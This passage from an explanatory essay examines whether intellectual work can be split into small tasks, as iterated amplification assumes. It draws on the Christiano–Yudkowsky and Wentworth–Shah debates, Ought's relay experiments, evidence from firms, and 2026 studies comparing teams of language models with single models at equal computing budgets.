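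The group discussions contained more remarks such as "too much" or "too little" than the notes of people working alone, and when there were more of these remarks, people made smaller errors afterwards. This suggests that members helped by correcting each other's intermediate guesses. They could do this because they all saw the whole question and every step of the reasoning. A factored version would ask one person how many storeys tall the Obelisk is and another how many steps a storey has, without telling either of them why. That might work well for this question, but someone would still have to see the whole question to choose the parts.

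More complex projects are also difficult because the plan itself often has to change. In 2017, Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine studied six teams of online workers who built websites by following a fixed sequence of tasks. The sequence helped them coordinate, but it often prevented them from changing the plan when they discovered a problem. The researchers concluded that fixed workflows may remain unable to handle complex work, because such work needs constant adaptation. These were case studies without a comparison group, so they are better evidence of how such plans fail than of how often they fail. Letting workers redesign the workflow as they go might avoid the problem, but they would then need to know more about the whole project.

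### Can small pieces add up to an insight?

Critics of iterated amplification consider results like these predictable. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined workers who know only arithmetic at the start, can learn algebra within a day, and each work for just that one day. He asked how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. He argued that they might carry out the steps of a program that could invent it, but the program would then be doing the thinking and none of the workers would understand the result.

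Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far people can break up cognitive work, and he hoped to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks. Another reply is that once someone has expressed an idea formally, different people can each hold a part of it. A group might also replace sudden insight with a search through many ideas, if it can tell which ones are good.

Both replies have some support. In the Equational Theories Project, people could combine thousands of formal proofs without reading them because a computer had checked them. But Tao had stated the questions precisely before anyone started, whereas Yudkowsky's workers would have to develop the concepts themselves. Ought's experiments don't settle the matter either, because they used problems that one person could solve within 90 minutes. If people can't split even those efficiently, that is discouraging, but we still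 don't know whether a better-organised group could eventually reach ideas that take an individual years.

### What firms show

Wentworth argued in 2022 that experience of companies had already answered the question, because anyone who has worked in one with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people split up intellectual work. One of his examples is a contract written by a business owner, who knows what it should achieve, and a lawyer, who knows the law. He thought an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one than the two of them together.

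An engineer who joined the discussion gave a similar reason. A team of ten can design a better device than any one of its members, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and come to understand much of the same material. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, but nobody will notice this if one person knows only about the laser and another only about the algorithm. Replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spend a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

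AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* argues that organisations routinely outperform individuals at intellectual work. For example, a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors, and ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. The paper describes its survey of the evidence as preliminary and incomplete.

The therapists only provide ten times as much labour. The hospital is a better example, because no doctor could learn every specialty in a working life. But its doctors have trained for years and can discuss a patient's whole case with each other. The hospital therefore shows that an organisation can know more than any of its members, but not that people with ten minutes and no context can do the same.

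The experiments in the AI Impacts survey don't close this gap. Most compare groups with individuals of similar average ability, which tests for weak synergy. In a 1938 study by Thorndike, groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, groups did better at twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In all these tasks, each member of a group could see the whole problem.

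Wentworth's evidence has limits too. Companies keep hiring people, which they would probably not do if dividing the work never helped. He accepts that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person, because they have more labour. He doubts only that they can do so when each does a small task and nobody understands much of the whole. Real firms rarely work that way, so their successes and failures are both indirect evidence about whether it can succeed.

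### Would copies do better than colleagues?

Defenders of amplification also argue that copies of an AI model would avoid many of firms' problems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that economists usually explain the inefficiencies of organisations by assuming that people have different interests. Most of those inefficiencies would disappear from their models if everyone wanted the same thing.

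Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. People still have to find out which task matters most and whose work caused a mistake. Laboratory evidence partly supports him because some process losses, such as failing to mention a fact that only one person knows, can occur even when everyone shares a goal. Ought's volunteer programmers had no obvious reason to work against each other, and they still didn't find the bug.

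Part of Shah's reply is that if each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification would approximate an organisation of 2^100 workers, or about 10^30. He argues that a group so large could use strategies no human organisation has tried. Wentworth objects that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that it is only a guess that this trend would suddenly reverse at an enormous size.

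He also worries that in a very large tree of workers, even if everyone is honest, some will return messages that are persuasive but wrong, and others will pass the most persuasive ones upwards. This can happen on a small scale too, as it did when the schoolchildren couldn't talk their groups out of a tempting wrong answer about the stamp collector. More workers will also produce more good ideas, but the group benefits only if it can tell them from the persuasive mistakes.

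Shah's most promising argument is that copies of a model could learn a protocol, a detailed set of rules for dividing and combining work. Teaching a protocol to a thousand employees takes a thousand times as much effort as teaching it to one, but developers could train a single model and then copy it. Wentworth accepted this argument, but said that researchers should then make testing protocols on people a high priority. Nobody had tested them thoroughly. Ought found that players usually needed several turns just to learn to leave the next person a useful task instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. A stable team that had practised for months might have done much better.

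The relay also couldn't show which side was right, because both expected poor results. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that splitting one of the harder problems into ten-minute turns would take more than 50 times as much work as solving it alone. He thought the players might never solve it unless one of them could do so in a single turn. He later wrote that he would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns. Wentworth had also expected Ought's experiments to fail. To distinguish their views, researchers would need to test a practised team with longer turns, which Shah expects to succeed and Wentworth presumably doesn't.

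### Teams of language models

Researchers can now test some of these arguments on copies of a language model, which can all follow the same protocol. But a team of models usually does more computing than one model, so it may do better only because of the extra computing.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by limiting the total text that a single model or a whole team could write while reasoning, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Their questions required several facts in sequence, such as finding a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place. In the team design closest to Ought's relay, a planner divided the question into steps, each worker did one step and passed on a message, and another copy of the model combined the results.

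These are the average scores across four models and two sets of questions.

| Share of answers correct | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Workers on parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Two models that debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, teams of models scored higher than a single model, but Tran and Kiela note that this is too few tokens for any useful reasoning. At every larger budget, a single model was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

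Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. If C is all the information given to a single model, M is the set of messages that a team produces from C, and Y is the right answer, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much information one variable gives about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. Splitting the problem therefore can't improve on a single model that uses all its information perfectly.

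Tran and Kiela acknowledge that a team might do better with long or confusing material, because real models don't use it perfectly. The theorem also doesn't apply when members start with different facts, as in a hidden profile. And because it concerns only information, it doesn't account for the effort needed to find an answer. The statement of a mathematical problem may fully determine the answer, yet finding it can take years.

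Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, found something similar with simulated household tasks. They gave a single model and a team of a planner, a worker and a critic equal computing budgets for improving their instructions. The team then did no better in any meaningful sense, completing 103 of 134 tasks to the single model's 101, although it used 1.8 times as much computing during the test. The planner and critic contributed almost nothing. All three roles used the same small model, which may not have been capable enough to perform them differently.

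Both experiments used copies of one model. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) also formed teams of four different models, which discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their experts, even though four models in discussion use more computing than one. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. In survival exercises like the plane-crash task, teams did worse than the member with the expert information, even when the researchers told them which member that was.

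The gap on the standard tests is weaker evidence against teams than it seems, because Pappu and colleagues defined the expert separately for each question, as a model that answered it correctly. A team could fall well short of this "truth wins" standard and still outscore its best single model over the whole test.

Teams of AI models do better than a single model on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, team designs and tasks, using the same amount of computing for teams and single models. Teams whose members coordinated without a leader did 9.2% better than a single model at finding things on websites, where they could explore many pages at once. Every team design did 39% to 70% worse than a single model at planning, where each step limits what can come next.

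Iterated amplification doesn't require a team to outperform a single model that uses the same amount of computing, but extra computing doesn't guarantee even a slight improvement. When Dylan and colleagues let the team use two to three times as much computing as the single model, the team only matched the single model's performance.
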